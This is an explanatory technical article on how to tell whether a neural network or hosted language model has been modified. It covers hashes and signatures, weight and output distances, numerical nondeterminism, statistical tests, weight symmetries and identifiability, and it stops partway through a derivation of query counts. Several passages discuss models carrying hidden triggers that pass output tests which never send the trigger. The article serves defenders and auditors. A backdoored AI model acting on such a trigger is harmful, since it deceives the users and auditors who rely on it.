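# Detecting changes to neural networks by comparing weights or comparing outputs

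## What it means to say that a neural network has been modified

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Training sets their values, and developers release a model by releasing a file that contains them. People who download such a file, or who pay to use a model running on another company's machines, mostly trust that they have the model its maker described. Those who want to check can compare the weights with those of a reference model (a trusted original), or send both models the same inputs and compare the outputs.

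A model may need checking for both ordinary and malicious changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) notes that companies serving language models may change their hardware or software, retrain a model after users find a way around its safeguards, or quietly substitute a cheaper version. An insider or a compromised supplier may also plant something malicious. In 2025, the version of the chatbot Grok on the platform X ran three times with an altered system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. Its developer blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the other. Altering a system prompt can change a service's behaviour without changing any weight in the model file.

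Inside the network, the computation runs through a series of layers. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in their survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, write this as a composition of functions,

$$f = f^{(L)} \circ f^{(L-1)} \circ \cdots \circ f^{(1)},$$

in which each layer takes the output of the one before. A simple layer computes $h = \sigma(Wx + b)$: it multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix of weights $W$, adds a vector $b$, and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$ to every entry. Each entry of $h$ is the output of one unit, and units between the input and the final output are hidden units.

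A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a score $z_i$, called a logit, for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into next-token probabilities with the softmax formula

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

The temperature $T$ controls how strongly the probabilities favour the top-scoring tokens. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next.

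### Four questions

Someone who asks whether a model is "the real one" may be asking whether the file is the same, byte for byte, or whether the model computes the same function, giving the same output for every possible input. They may also be asking whether the models share an origin, meaning that one model's weights derive from the other's or both derive from a common ancestor's. Or they may be asking whether somebody has made a harmful change. Whether a change is harmful depends on what the model is for and who bears the consequences, and no formula alone can settle it.

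The answers come apart in quite ordinary cases.

| Suspect model, compared with the original | Same file? | Same function? | Shared origin? | Harmful change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantized copy (weights rounded to fewer bits) | No | Nearly | Yes | Usually not |
| Distilled student (a fresh network that learns to imitate the original's outputs) | No | Similar at best | No | Not in itself |
| Copy with its hidden units in a different order | No | Yes, apart from rounding | Yes | No |
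| Copy with a hidden trigger (an input pattern that sets off planted behaviour) | No | Only on inputs without the trigger | Yes | Yes |

The entry for the distilled student follows the definition in *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026), which counts two models as related only if one inherited weights from the other or both inherited weights from a common ancestor. A student that starts from fresh random weights is therefore unrelated to its teacher, even if it mimics the teacher perfectly. A dispute over copying may depend on this distinction, because similar answers alone do not show that anybody took the weights.

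Identical files compute the same function when run on the same software and hardware, but different files can also compute the same function, as the reordered copy shows. Answering the first three questions doesn't settle the fourth, because the original network may itself have been harmful.

### Hashes and signatures

The question about the file is by far the easiest of the four. A cryptographic hash function condenses a file into a short string called a digest. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit digest whether the file holds a paragraph or a hundred billion weights. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), the US government specification for these functions, states that any change to the input will, with very high probability, change the digest, and that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same digest. If the digest of a downloaded file matches the digest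 of the original, the files are for practical purposes identical.

Comparing digests also requires a trustworthy copy of the original's digest, and an attacker who can replace a model on a website can often replace the digest printed beside it. Digital signatures address this problem by having the publisher sign the release with a private key, so that anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an industry standard in which the publisher lists every file in the release with its hash and signs the whole list once. The list can cover the configuration and the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) as well as the weights. A recipient first checks the signature, then recomputes the hashes of the files on disk and compares them with the list. OpenSSF,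 the open-source security foundation behind the standard, has worked with NVIDIA and Google to build it into their model catalogues, NGC and Kaggle.

A valid signature is strong evidence only that nobody has altered the files since the key holder signed them. An insider could have tampered with the model after training but before signing, so *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), by the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, recommends that producers sign as early as possible. CoSAI also states that signing does not inherently guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. Similarly, Tanveer (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that a correct checksum supplied with a malicious model confirms only that the model arrived intact.

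Hashes also don't show how large a change is. Rounding one weight in its last decimal place gives a digest as unlike the original's as the digest of an unrelated file. Fine-tuning (further training on new data) and quantization therefore break the match, and CoSAI asks whoever makes such a derived model to issue a new signature for it. That signature identifies who made the new file, but how much the new model differs from the old one has to be measured separately.

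### Distances and divergences

A weight distance treats all the weights of a model as one long list $\theta$ and compares it with the corresponding list $\theta'$ of another. The Euclidean or L2 distance is

$$\lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_k (\theta_k - \theta'_k)^2}.$$

For a single weight matrix, the same sum over all its entries gives the Frobenius distance, $\lVert W - W' \rVert_F$. Cosine similarity compares directions instead of lengths:

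$$\cos(\theta, \theta') = \frac{\sum_k \theta_k \theta'_k}{\lVert \theta \rVert_2 \, \lVert \theta' \rVert_2}.$$

The cosine similarity between two lists of weights equals 1 when the lists point the same way, and one minus this value is the cosine distance. Doubling every weight in a model leaves the cosine distance at zero but gives an L2 distance equal to the norm of the original weights. Both distances compare weight number $k$ in one file with weight number $k$ in the other, so they require models of the same shape, and merely reordering the hidden units can make them large.

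Output tests use other measures. The simplest is the rate of label disagreement: the share of $N$ inputs on which the two models give different top answers,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{\hat{c}_i \neq \hat{c}'_i\},$$

where $\hat{c}_i$ and $\hat{c}'_i$ are the two models' answers to input $i$ and the bracket counts 1 when they differ. As Klabunde and colleagues point out, accuracy limits how high this rate can go. Two classifiers that are each wrong on 5% of inputs can disagree on at most 10% of them, however different they are inside.

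Where the probabilities themselves are visible, a tester can compare whole distributions. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from $p$ to $q$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

It is zero only when the distributions are equal. It changes if $p$ and $q$ swap places, and it becomes infinite if $q$ gives zero probability to something that $p$ allows. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids both difficulties by comparing each distribution with their average, $m = \tfrac12(p+q)$:

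$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(p, q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, m).$$

Suppose one model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Both models have the same top answer, so their disagreement, measured by top answers alone, is zero. The KL divergence is about 0.022 and the Jensen–Shannon divergence about 0.0055, using natural logarithms. For a language model, testers usually average these measures over many positions in many texts.

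None of these numbers comes with a threshold above which a network counts as modified. Tanveer fine-tuned the small language model GPT-2 twice, changing only the random seed. Although nobody had tampered with either resulting model, the mean KL divergence between them was 0.0566, and it ranged from 0.030 to 0.103 on individual prompts.

### Differences with no tampering behind them

An unmodified file can give different answers to the same prompt. The most familiar cause is sampling. At any temperature above zero, the software draws the next token at random, so two runs often diverge within a sentence. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. In exact arithmetic, every run would then give the same output.

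Computers store numbers in formats of limited precision, so their arithmetic is not exact. FP32 uses 32 bits, while FP16 and BF16 use 16 bits and divide them differently. In both 16-bit formats, 1.00012 is rounded to 1.0. Rounding also makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. In double precision, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, whereas $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1.

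Errors this small can change a language model's output when the top two candidates for the next token are nearly tied. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, ran the same models on the same hardware in BF16 and in FP16, and between 49% and 100% of the greedy outputs differed, depending on the model and the task. They traced the differences to near-ties. In one set of 100 mathematics prompts, 59 outputs diverged. At the first differing token, the median gap between the top two logits was about 0.00001, against 5.9 in comparable outputs that agreed. After one token changes, the model continues from different text, so everything that follows may change too.

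How much the switch of format matters depends on what the tester compares. On a set of programming problems, one of the models produced identical text in the two formats only 26% of the time, but the two programs either both passed or both failed in 98% of cases. On school mathematics, switching formats changed whether the same model's final answer was right on 19% of prompts.

Hardware has similar effects. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size (the number of requests processed together). For one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on competition mathematics, accuracy under greedy decoding had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across these combinations in BF16 and did not vary in FP32.

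Customers of a hosted service cannot hold the batch size fixed, because it depends on how many other people are using the service. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI laboratory Thinking Machines, identifies this variation in batch size as the main reason hosted models give varying answers at temperature zero. It notes that a GPU repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data returns identical bits every time, but that a different batch size can change the order in which the GPU adds the numbers, which can change the result. Engineers can remove this effect. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports tests of a serving program in which 50 trials gave as many as 18 distinct outputs in normal operation and only one in deterministic mode. A tester who controls both machines can therefore make exact comparison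 meaningful, but a customer of a commercial provider can do so only if the provider offers a deterministic mode.

Quantization is a harder case because it does change the weights. Publishers often openly release quantized versions of their models that fit on smaller machines. If a provider advertises the full model and serves a quantized one to save money, the customer has grounds for complaint, but the provider has not sabotaged the model. Whether a test should flag quantization depends on what the provider promised.

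### False alarms and power

Using a test requires knowing how its measurements vary when there is nothing to detect. This distribution is called the null distribution. The p-value is the probability, under the null distribution, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. The tester fixes a significance level $\alpha$ in advance, say 0.01, and raises an alarm if the p-value falls below it. An alarm when nothing has changed is a false alarm, and a correctly calibrated test raises one in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of such cases. Checking one unchanged service every hour at $\alpha = 0.01$ would still produce about 88 false alarms a year on average.

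One way to build a null distribution is to shuffle the data. Chauvin and colleagues collect $N$ responses from each of two services and compute a statistic $S$ that measures the gap between the two groups. They then pool the $2N$ responses, deal them at random into two new groups, and compute the statistic again, repeating this $B$ times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a gap at least as large as the real one:

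$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathbf{1}\{S^{(b)} \geq S\}.$$

If the two services' responses came from the same distribution, the original grouping should look like any other. A small p-value shows that the services differ, but not why. Chauvin and colleagues deliberately count a GPU change as a modification because it can also disrupt applications that rely on the service. An auditor looking for tampered weights needs a null distribution that includes GPU changes.

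For tests of shared origin, the natural null distribution comes from comparing the reference model with models known to be unrelated to it. Thakur and Khoury flag a suspect model only if it scores higher than all $n$ unrelated models, which bounds the p-value at $1/(n+1)$. A p-value of 0.05 therefore requires 19 unrelated models that are also independent of one another. Nineteen fine-tuned versions of one base model provide much less information than nineteen separate training runs, and few organisations have trained large models of the same design from scratch.

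Power is the probability that the test raises an alarm when there is a change. It rises with the number of queries and the size of the change, and a stricter $\alpha$ lowers it. Power always refers to a particular kind of change. If a modified model's outputs differ from the original's only when a hidden trigger is present, a test that never sends the trigger will raise an alarm no more often than it would for the original. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence of safety unless someone has measured the test's power against the change in question.

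### What the tester can see

Which of these measurements a tester can make depends on their access to the network. With white-box access, a tester can read the weights and compute any of the measures above. With black-box access, a tester can only send inputs and see the outputs; *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this as typical of most current third-party evaluations. With grey-box access, a tester can also see output probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities (the logarithms of the next-token probabilities) on request, and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.

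Papers use the term "grey-box" differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses it for partial access to a model's internals, including access to log-probabilities. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a grey-box investigator is typically a firm that deploys somebody else's model and has its own logs and prompts, but not the weights.

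Whether the tester has a reference model is separate from how much access they have to the suspect model, and often as important. An investigator with full access to a suspect file but no trusted original cannot compare the two sets of weights, and can only search the suspect weights for oddities. A customer who can only query a service advertised as running a public model is in some ways better off, since they can run the public version themselves and compare answers. If the model is proprietary, the best available reference may be a record of the service's earlier responses. Such a record can reveal changes made after it begins, but not earlier ones, because the baseline would then come from a model that had already been altered.

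## Why very different weights can compute the same function

A measured difference between two sets of weights is hard to interpret because a network usually has a vast number of other weight settings that give the same output for every input. A function-preserving change moves the network from one of these settings to another. Some of these changes, called symmetries, preserve the function of every network with a given design. Others do so only when the weights have particular values.

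### Reordering the hidden units

Take a network with one hidden layer of $h$ units:

$$y = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x + b_1) + b_2.$$

Row $i$ of $W_1$ and entry $i$ of $b_1$ hold the incoming weights and the bias of unit $i$, and column $i$ of $W_2$ holds its outgoing weights. If we reorder the units and move each unit's weights and bias along with it, the last layer still adds up the same contributions.

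In algebra, a permutation matrix $P$ does the reordering. It has a single 1 in each row and each column and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying a vector by $P$ shuffles its entries, and multiplying by the transpose $P^\top$ undoes the shuffle ($P^\top P = I$). The reordered network has the weights

$$W_1' = PW_1, \qquad b_1' = Pb_1, \qquad W_2' = W_2P^\top.$$

Because $\sigma$ treats every entry alike, shuffling before it gives the same result as shuffling after it: $\sigma(Pz) = P\sigma(z)$. The output is therefore

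$$W_2P^\top\sigma(PW_1x + Pb_1) + b_2 = W_2P^\top P\,\sigma(W_1x + b_1) + b_2 = y.$$

Reordering the hidden units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. This is called permutation symmetry. A layer of $h$ units has $h! = h(h-1)\cdots 1$ orderings, which is 3,628,800 for ten units. The counts for separate layers multiply, as Kozyra and Bronstein (2026) point out in *Interfaces and Modules*. Each of the twelve feed-forward layers in the smallest GPT-2 model has 3,072 hidden units, and 3,072! has more than 9,000 digits. In a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image, the channels can be reordered in the same way, but the entries within a filter cannot, because reordering them produces a different filter.

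Most other matrices cannot replace $P$ because they don't commute with $\sigma$, but this restriction disappears in a network without $\sigma$. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied two-layer linear networks, $y = W_2W_1x$. Changing the weights to $QW_1$ and $W_2Q^{-1}$, for any invertible matrix $Q$, gives an equivalent network with different hidden activity. In one demonstration, they chose weights that made a plot of the hidden activity look like an elephant, and the network still solved its task perfectly. Comparing hidden activity instead of weights therefore doesn't remove the ambiguity, although they found much less freedom to vary either one in networks that had to tolerate noise in their weights.

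### Rescaling a unit

A very common choice of $\sigma$ is the ReLU, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. For any $c > 0$,

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z).$$

Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ therefore leaves the output unchanged. Rescaling a whole layer this way replaces $W_1$, $b_1$ and $W_2$ with $DW_1$, $Db_1$ and $W_2D^{-1}$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with positive diagonal entries. Reordering units gives a finite number of equivalent networks, whereas rescaling gives a continuous family with one free parameter per hidden unit. Because $c$ can be arbitrarily large, the weights of two networks that compute the same function can be arbitrarily far apart.

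Other activation functions allow fewer such changes. The hyperbolic tangent satisfies $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$, so flipping the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged, but rescaling them does not. GELU and SiLU, smooth functions common in language models, allow neither, because $\sigma(\alpha z) = \alpha\sigma(z)$ holds for every $z$ only if $\alpha = 1$.

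The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) lists further cases. Batch normalization divides each unit's values by their spread across a batch of inputs, so multiplying the unit's incoming weights by a positive number has no effect, and later weights need no adjustment. Softmax probabilities stay the same when an equal amount is added to every logit. Adding one vector to every row of the final weight matrix does this, so an output test would detect the change if it compared logits but not if it compared probabilities.

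### A worked example

The function

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(3x) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

is a network with one input, two hidden units and no biases. It returns $3x$ for positive $x$ and $2|x|$ for negative $x$. Its incoming weights are 3 and −1 and its outgoing weights are 1 and 2, so its full list of weights is $(3, -1, 1, 2)$, with norm $\sqrt{15} \approx 3.87$.

| Change | New weights | L2 distance from original | Cosine similarity | $f(2)$ | $f(-2)$ |
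|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, −1, 1, 2) | 0 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Swap the two units | (−1, 3, 2, 1) | 5.83 | −0.13 | 6 | 4 |
| Rescale the first unit by 10 | (30, −1, 0.1, 2) | 27.01 | 0.82 | 6 | 4 |
| Set the second outgoing weight to zero | (3, −1, 1, 0) | 2 | 0.86 | 6 | 0 |

The swap and the rescaling leave every output unchanged. Deleting the second outgoing weight changes the output for every negative input but moves the weights the shortest distance. The damaged network is also the closest of the three to the original by cosine similarity. If a threshold is loose enough for the swapped network to pass, the damaged one will pass too. The swapped network is even farther from the original than a network with all four weights set to zero, which is at a distance of 3.87 and always returns 0.

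### Transformers

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector for each token, called the residual stream, and passes it through alternating attention and feed-forward layers. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output back to it. Attention layers combine information from different tokens, while feed-forward layers process each token separately.

A basic feed-forward layer is the one-hidden-layer network described above, so reordering its units is always an exact symmetry. Many recent models use a variant called SwiGLU, which computes hidden values in two branches, passes one branch through SiLU, and multiplies the results entry by entry. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, notes that this variant still allows a form of rescaling. The weights in the SiLU branch can't be rescaled, but multiplying a unit's weights in the other branch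 by $c$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$ leaves the function unchanged.

An attention layer consists of several heads whose results it adds up, so their order doesn't matter. With $X$ holding one row per token, a single head of width $d$ computes

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{XW_Q\,(XW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)XW_VW_O.$$

The query matrix $W_Q$ and the key matrix $W_K$ together determine how much each token attends to every other token. The value matrix $W_V$ and the output matrix $W_O$ determine what information passes between them. The first two affect the result only through the product $W_QW_K^\top$, and the last two only through $W_VW_O$. For any invertible $d \times d$ matrices $M$ and $N$, the replacements

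$$W_Q \to W_QM, \quad W_K \to W_K(M^{-1})^\top, \quad W_V \to W_VN, \quad W_O \to N^{-1}W_O$$

cancel out. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) explains why attention allows this and ordinary hidden layers do not: no entry-by-entry function sits between the paired matrices. The smallest GPT-2 has 144 heads of width 64, and $M$ and $N$ each have 4,096 free entries. The model's weights can therefore vary in about 1.2 million independent directions, roughly 1% of its parameter count, through these changes of basis alone.

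The value–output change holds whatever position encoding the model uses, but the query–key change doesn't. Attention by itself takes no account of word order, so designers add information about position. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, compared two common methods. Sinusoidal encoding adds a fixed vector for each position to the input, which leaves the symmetries of the attention layer intact. Rotary encoding (RoPE), now widespread in large models, instead rotates the queries and keys by angles that depend on position. The score between tokens $m$ and $n$ then contains

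$$x_mW_Q\,R_{m-n}W_K^\top x_n^\top,$$

where the rotation $R_{m-n}$ separates the two matrices. $M$ cancels only if it commutes with the rotation for every distance between tokens. RoPE turns the coordinates in pairs, each pair at its own rate, so $M$ can only rotate and stretch each pair separately. In a head of width 64, this cuts the free numbers in $M$ from 4,096 to 64. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) adds that if several pairs turn at the same rate, $M$ can also mix those pairs with one another.

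The bias that some models add to the keys is a more extreme case. Kozyra and Bronstein note that without RoPE, one can change this bias to any value, because the change shifts all of a token's attention scores by the same amount, which doesn't affect the softmax's output. With RoPE, the shift generally varies with position, so it no longer cancels.

Whether a transformer's residual stream can be rotated without changing the function depends on the normalization, as *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) explains. Every layer reads the stream and writes to it through matrices that can absorb a rotation, and normalization is the only other operation on the stream. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, which a rotation leaves unchanged. Once the learned scales that follow RMSNorm are folded into the next matrices,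 the whole stream can be rotated without changing the function. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries, and an arbitrary rotation changes that mean. A LayerNorm model therefore has to be rewritten first, by folding the subtraction into neighbouring matrices and replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm. Reordering the stream's coordinates works under LayerNorm without this rewriting, provided that the learned scales and shifts are reordered too. A fixed position vector added from outside the weights can prevent even reordering, because its entries stay in their original order.

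All these symmetries are exact in ideal arithmetic. To check that they hold on real machines, Kim rescaled the attention heads of language classifiers, an image classifier, two sizes of GPT-2 and a 1.1-billion-parameter Llama-style model. The rescaling changed none of the classifiers' labels. The language models' top next token changed in only one case, a layer of GPT-2-large, where rounding altered it at 0.0492% of positions.

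Kim was mainly concerned with quantities computed from a model's gradients, which measure how quickly its error changes as each weight changes. One common way to shrink a model is to delete the attention heads with the smallest gradients. Kim applied this rule to two versions of a sentiment classifier that made identical predictions and differed only in the scaling of their heads. The rule selected 22 heads in each version, but the two selections differed in four heads. After the deletions, one version was 94.84% accurate and the other 50.92%, close to guessing.

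### Whether other function-preserving changes exist

If reordering and rescaling were the only changes to a ReLU network's weights that preserved its function, an auditor could undo them and compare the weights directly. A network is called identifiable, up to these symmetries, if every other network of the same shape that computes the same function is a reordered or rescaled copy of it. If no reordering and rescaling makes another network of the same shape match an identifiable one, the two networks compute different functions.

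The theory is most complete for tanh networks. Zhao and colleagues recount results from the early 1990s showing that, under mild conditions, two tanh networks with the same function have the same architecture and the same weights, up to reordering and sign flips. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Petzka and colleagues proved in 2020 that there are no further symmetries unless two units switch on and off along the same boundary. Results for deeper networks are weaker. Phuong and Lampert showed that identifiable networks exist in every architecture whose layers never widen from input to output, and Grigsby and colleagues proved a similar result for architectures whose layers are all at least as wide as the input. Neither result establishes that a particular pair of networks is identifiable.

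Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, gave conditions on the network itself. A ReLU network's output is made of flat pieces that meet at creases, and each crease marks the inputs at which some unit switches on or off. For a unit in the first layer, these inputs form a flat surface whose equation gives the unit's incoming weights, up to scale. The surface for a later unit bends where it crosses the surface of an earlier one, and the amount of bending reveals the weight between them. The creases determine all the hidden layers' weights, up to reordering and rescaling, if

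- the network is fully connected, and neighbouring pieces always have different linear formulas;
- the switching surfaces of every two connected units cross somewhere; and
- the network isn't one of a set of exceptions so thin that random weights would land in it with probability zero.

They also turned the proof into an algorithm that only needs to query the network. They tested it on small networks in which most layers had ten units. It recovered the first-layer weights very accurately but sometimes missed a small fraction of the second-layer weights.

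The most useful of these theorems for output tests may be the one in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres, 2023). It gives a sufficient condition under which two networks of the same architecture that agree on only part of the input space must be reordered or rescaled copies of each other, and therefore agree on every input. The theorem requires exact agreement, which a finite sample of rounded outputs cannot establish.

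Outside these conditions, networks can have hidden symmetries. In the simplest case, a unit stays at zero for every input the network can receive, so its outgoing weights can take any value. If two units are identical, their outgoing weights can also change in any way that keeps their total the same. Rolnick and Körding point out that if a second-layer unit is off whenever a particular first-layer unit is on, slightly changing the weight between them has no effect. This arrangement usually survives small changes to the other weights, so networks of this kind occupy a nonzero share of the space of possible weights. Zhao and colleagues summarize experiments in which Grigsby and colleagues found that hidden symmetries were less likely in networks with wider inputs and layers, and more likely in deeper networks.

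A subtler hidden symmetry requires two layers. Consider

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - 4\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+3) - 8\big).$$

Both networks output $2x - 2$ when $x$ is above 1, and zero otherwise. The inner unit switches on at $x = -1$ in the first network and at $x = -3$ in the second, but the outer unit is still off at both points, so neither switch affects the output. No rescaling turns one network into the other, because rescaling the inner unit multiplies its weight and bias by the same factor, which leaves the point where it switches on unchanged.

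Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, worked out exactly when such things happen in networks with two hidden layers and an output layer, provided that the first hidden layer has at least two units and is no wider than the input. For generic weights, meaning weights without exact coincidences among them, such a network fails to be identifiable if and only if at least one of three conditions holds:

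- some unit in the second hidden layer has only negative incoming weights and a negative bias, so it never switches on;
- some unit there has only positive incoming weights and a positive bias, so it never switches off; or
- one first-layer unit has positive weights to every second-layer unit, while all the other weights into the second layer and all its biases are negative, as in the example above.

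Only the signs of the second layer's weights and biases matter. With $n_1$ units in the first hidden layer and $n_2$ in the second, the identifiable share of all possible weights lies between

$$1 - n_2 2^{-n_1} - n_1 2^{-n_1n_2} \quad\text{and}\quad \left(1 - 2^{-(n_1+1)}\right)^{n_2}.$$

With ten units in each layer, the share is between 99.0% and 99.5%. If the second layer has 1,000 units, the share is at most 61%, because there are many more chances for at least one unit to be always on or always off. These figures hold if every combination of signs is equally likely, but training may favour some combinations.

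The same work gives an algorithm that decides whether two such networks compute the same function, in time polynomial in their size. The algorithm requires generic weights and doesn't extend easily to deeper networks, where every pair of neighbouring layers can be identifiable even when the whole network is not, so checking the layers two at a time is not enough. Transformers are further from a solution. Tran and colleagues proved that, for a single attention layer with RoPE, the symmetries described above are the only ones if the layer's matrices have full rank and its heads are distinct. They know of no complete account of the symmetries across all layers of a deep model.

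### What a weight distance can prove

An L2 distance of zero means every weight is equal, so the two networks compute the same function as long as their architecture and configuration also match. A cosine distance of zero is weaker evidence because it ignores overall scale. Doubling all four weights in the worked example keeps the cosine distance from the original at zero but multiplies every output by four.

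A large raw distance between two networks' weights does not show that they compute different functions. Kutomanov (2026), in *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks*, draws the same conclusion for ReLU networks, reasoning that reordering and rescaling can give one function many different sets of weights. A large distance also does not imply that anyone tried to disguise the model. As Kim notes, some quantization methods first even out the range of weights in adjacent layers, or move scale from the hidden activations into the weights, and one method for shrinking transformers rotates the internal representation before deleting parts of it. These preparatory steps preserve the function but can change the weights greatly.

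Researchers have two main ways round the problem. Alignment searches for the best match between the two models' units before measuring the distance, and invariants such as $W_QW_K^\top$ stay the same under a given set of changes. Neither turns weight distance into a general measure of how differently two networks behave. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite a theorem about networks of any depth with at least three units in the first hidden layer. The theorem shows that some sequences of these networks have outputs that all shrink towards zero while their weights grow without limit, whichever equivalent weights are chosen. Two networks can therefore have almost the same outputs but weights that remain far apart even after the best possible alignment.

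## How small weight changes show up in outputs

Two networks can have very different weights and identical outputs. If their weights are close together, though, their outputs cannot be arbitrarily far apart. For a given input $x$, and for weights that stay within some bounded region,

$$\lVert f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta'}(x) \rVert \le C_x \, \lVert \theta - \theta' \rVert.$$

This is a Lipschitz bound with constant $C_x$. If $C_x$ were 5, a weight distance of 0.01 could change the output by at most 0.05. In practice, the constants that mathematicians can prove are far larger than 5.

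### Why the bound is rarely useful

Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, quote a known constant for fully connected ReLU networks. With $L$ layers, at most $W$ units in a layer, and weight matrices whose operator norm (the most a matrix can stretch a vector) is at most $R$, it is

$$C_x = (W\lVert x\rVert_\infty + 1)\,W L^2 R^{L-1}.$$

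Here $\lVert x\rVert_\infty$ is the largest absolute value of any input entry, and the weight distance is the largest change to any single weight. For ten layers of 1,000 units, with $R = 2$ and inputs no larger than 1, the constant is about $5 \times 10^{10}$. If no weight changes by more than a millionth, the bound allows the output to change by about 51,000, or by 100 if $R = 1$.

The constant is large because it covers the worst case, in which every layer amplifies the error as much as its matrix allows and the errors of all the units add up instead of cancelling. Rescaling can also move the weights any distance without changing the output, so the bound can exceed the true change by any factor. For the same reason, a small difference in outputs does not imply a small difference in weights.

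Gonon and colleagues remove the rescaling problem by comparing products of weights. For every path from an input to an output, they multiply the weights along the path, and they collect the products in a list $\Phi(\theta)$. Rescaling a unit multiplies one weight on each path through it by $c$ and divides the next by $c$, so the products stay the same. If no weight changes sign between the two networks, then

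$$\lVert f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta'}(x)\rVert_1 \le \max(\lVert x\rVert_\infty, 1)\,\lVert \Phi(\theta) - \Phi(\theta')\rVert_1,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up absolute values.

The two-unit network from the previous section, $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, has two paths, with products $3 \times 1 = 3$ and $-1 \times 2 = -2$. Rescaling the first unit by 10 leaves the first product at $30 \times 0.1 = 3$, so the path distance is zero, although the L2 distance was 27. Deleting the second outgoing weight changes the products to 3 and 0, a path distance of 2. At $x = -2$ the bound is $2 \times 2 = 4$, and the output falls by exactly 4. Swapping the two units changes the signs of some weights, so the theorem no longer applies.

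A large network has too many paths to list, but two forward passes are enough to compute the path distance exactly if the second network is a copy of the first with some weights set to zero (pruned) or with every weight rounded towards zero. The theorem covers most components of image networks but not attention, so it doesn't apply to transformers.

### How many queries a small change requires

A Lipschitz bound is the same for every direction of weight change, although a network may be very sensitive to some directions and insensitive to others. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) worked out how the direction of a change affects a black-box test that sends one prompt to a language model many times and records the first token of each answer.

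Let the change move the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta + \epsilon h$, where $h$ is a direction (a vector of length 1) and $\epsilon$ is the size of the step. Let $p$ be the list of next-token probabilities for the prompt, leaving out one token because the probabilities must add up to 1. For a small step,

$$p_{\text{new}} \approx p + \epsilon J h.$$

The matrix $J$ is the Jacobian. It has a row for each token and a column for each weight, and each entry is the rate at which that token's probability changes with that weight.

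The tester doesn't see $p$, only the share of $n$ answers in which each token appears. These shares vary around the true probabilities with covariance $F/n$, where $F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$. For a single quantity, one would divide the squared shift by the variance to see how far it stands out from the noise. The equivalent for a whole list of probabilities is

$$n\epsilon^2 \; h^\top J^\top F^{-1} J h.$$

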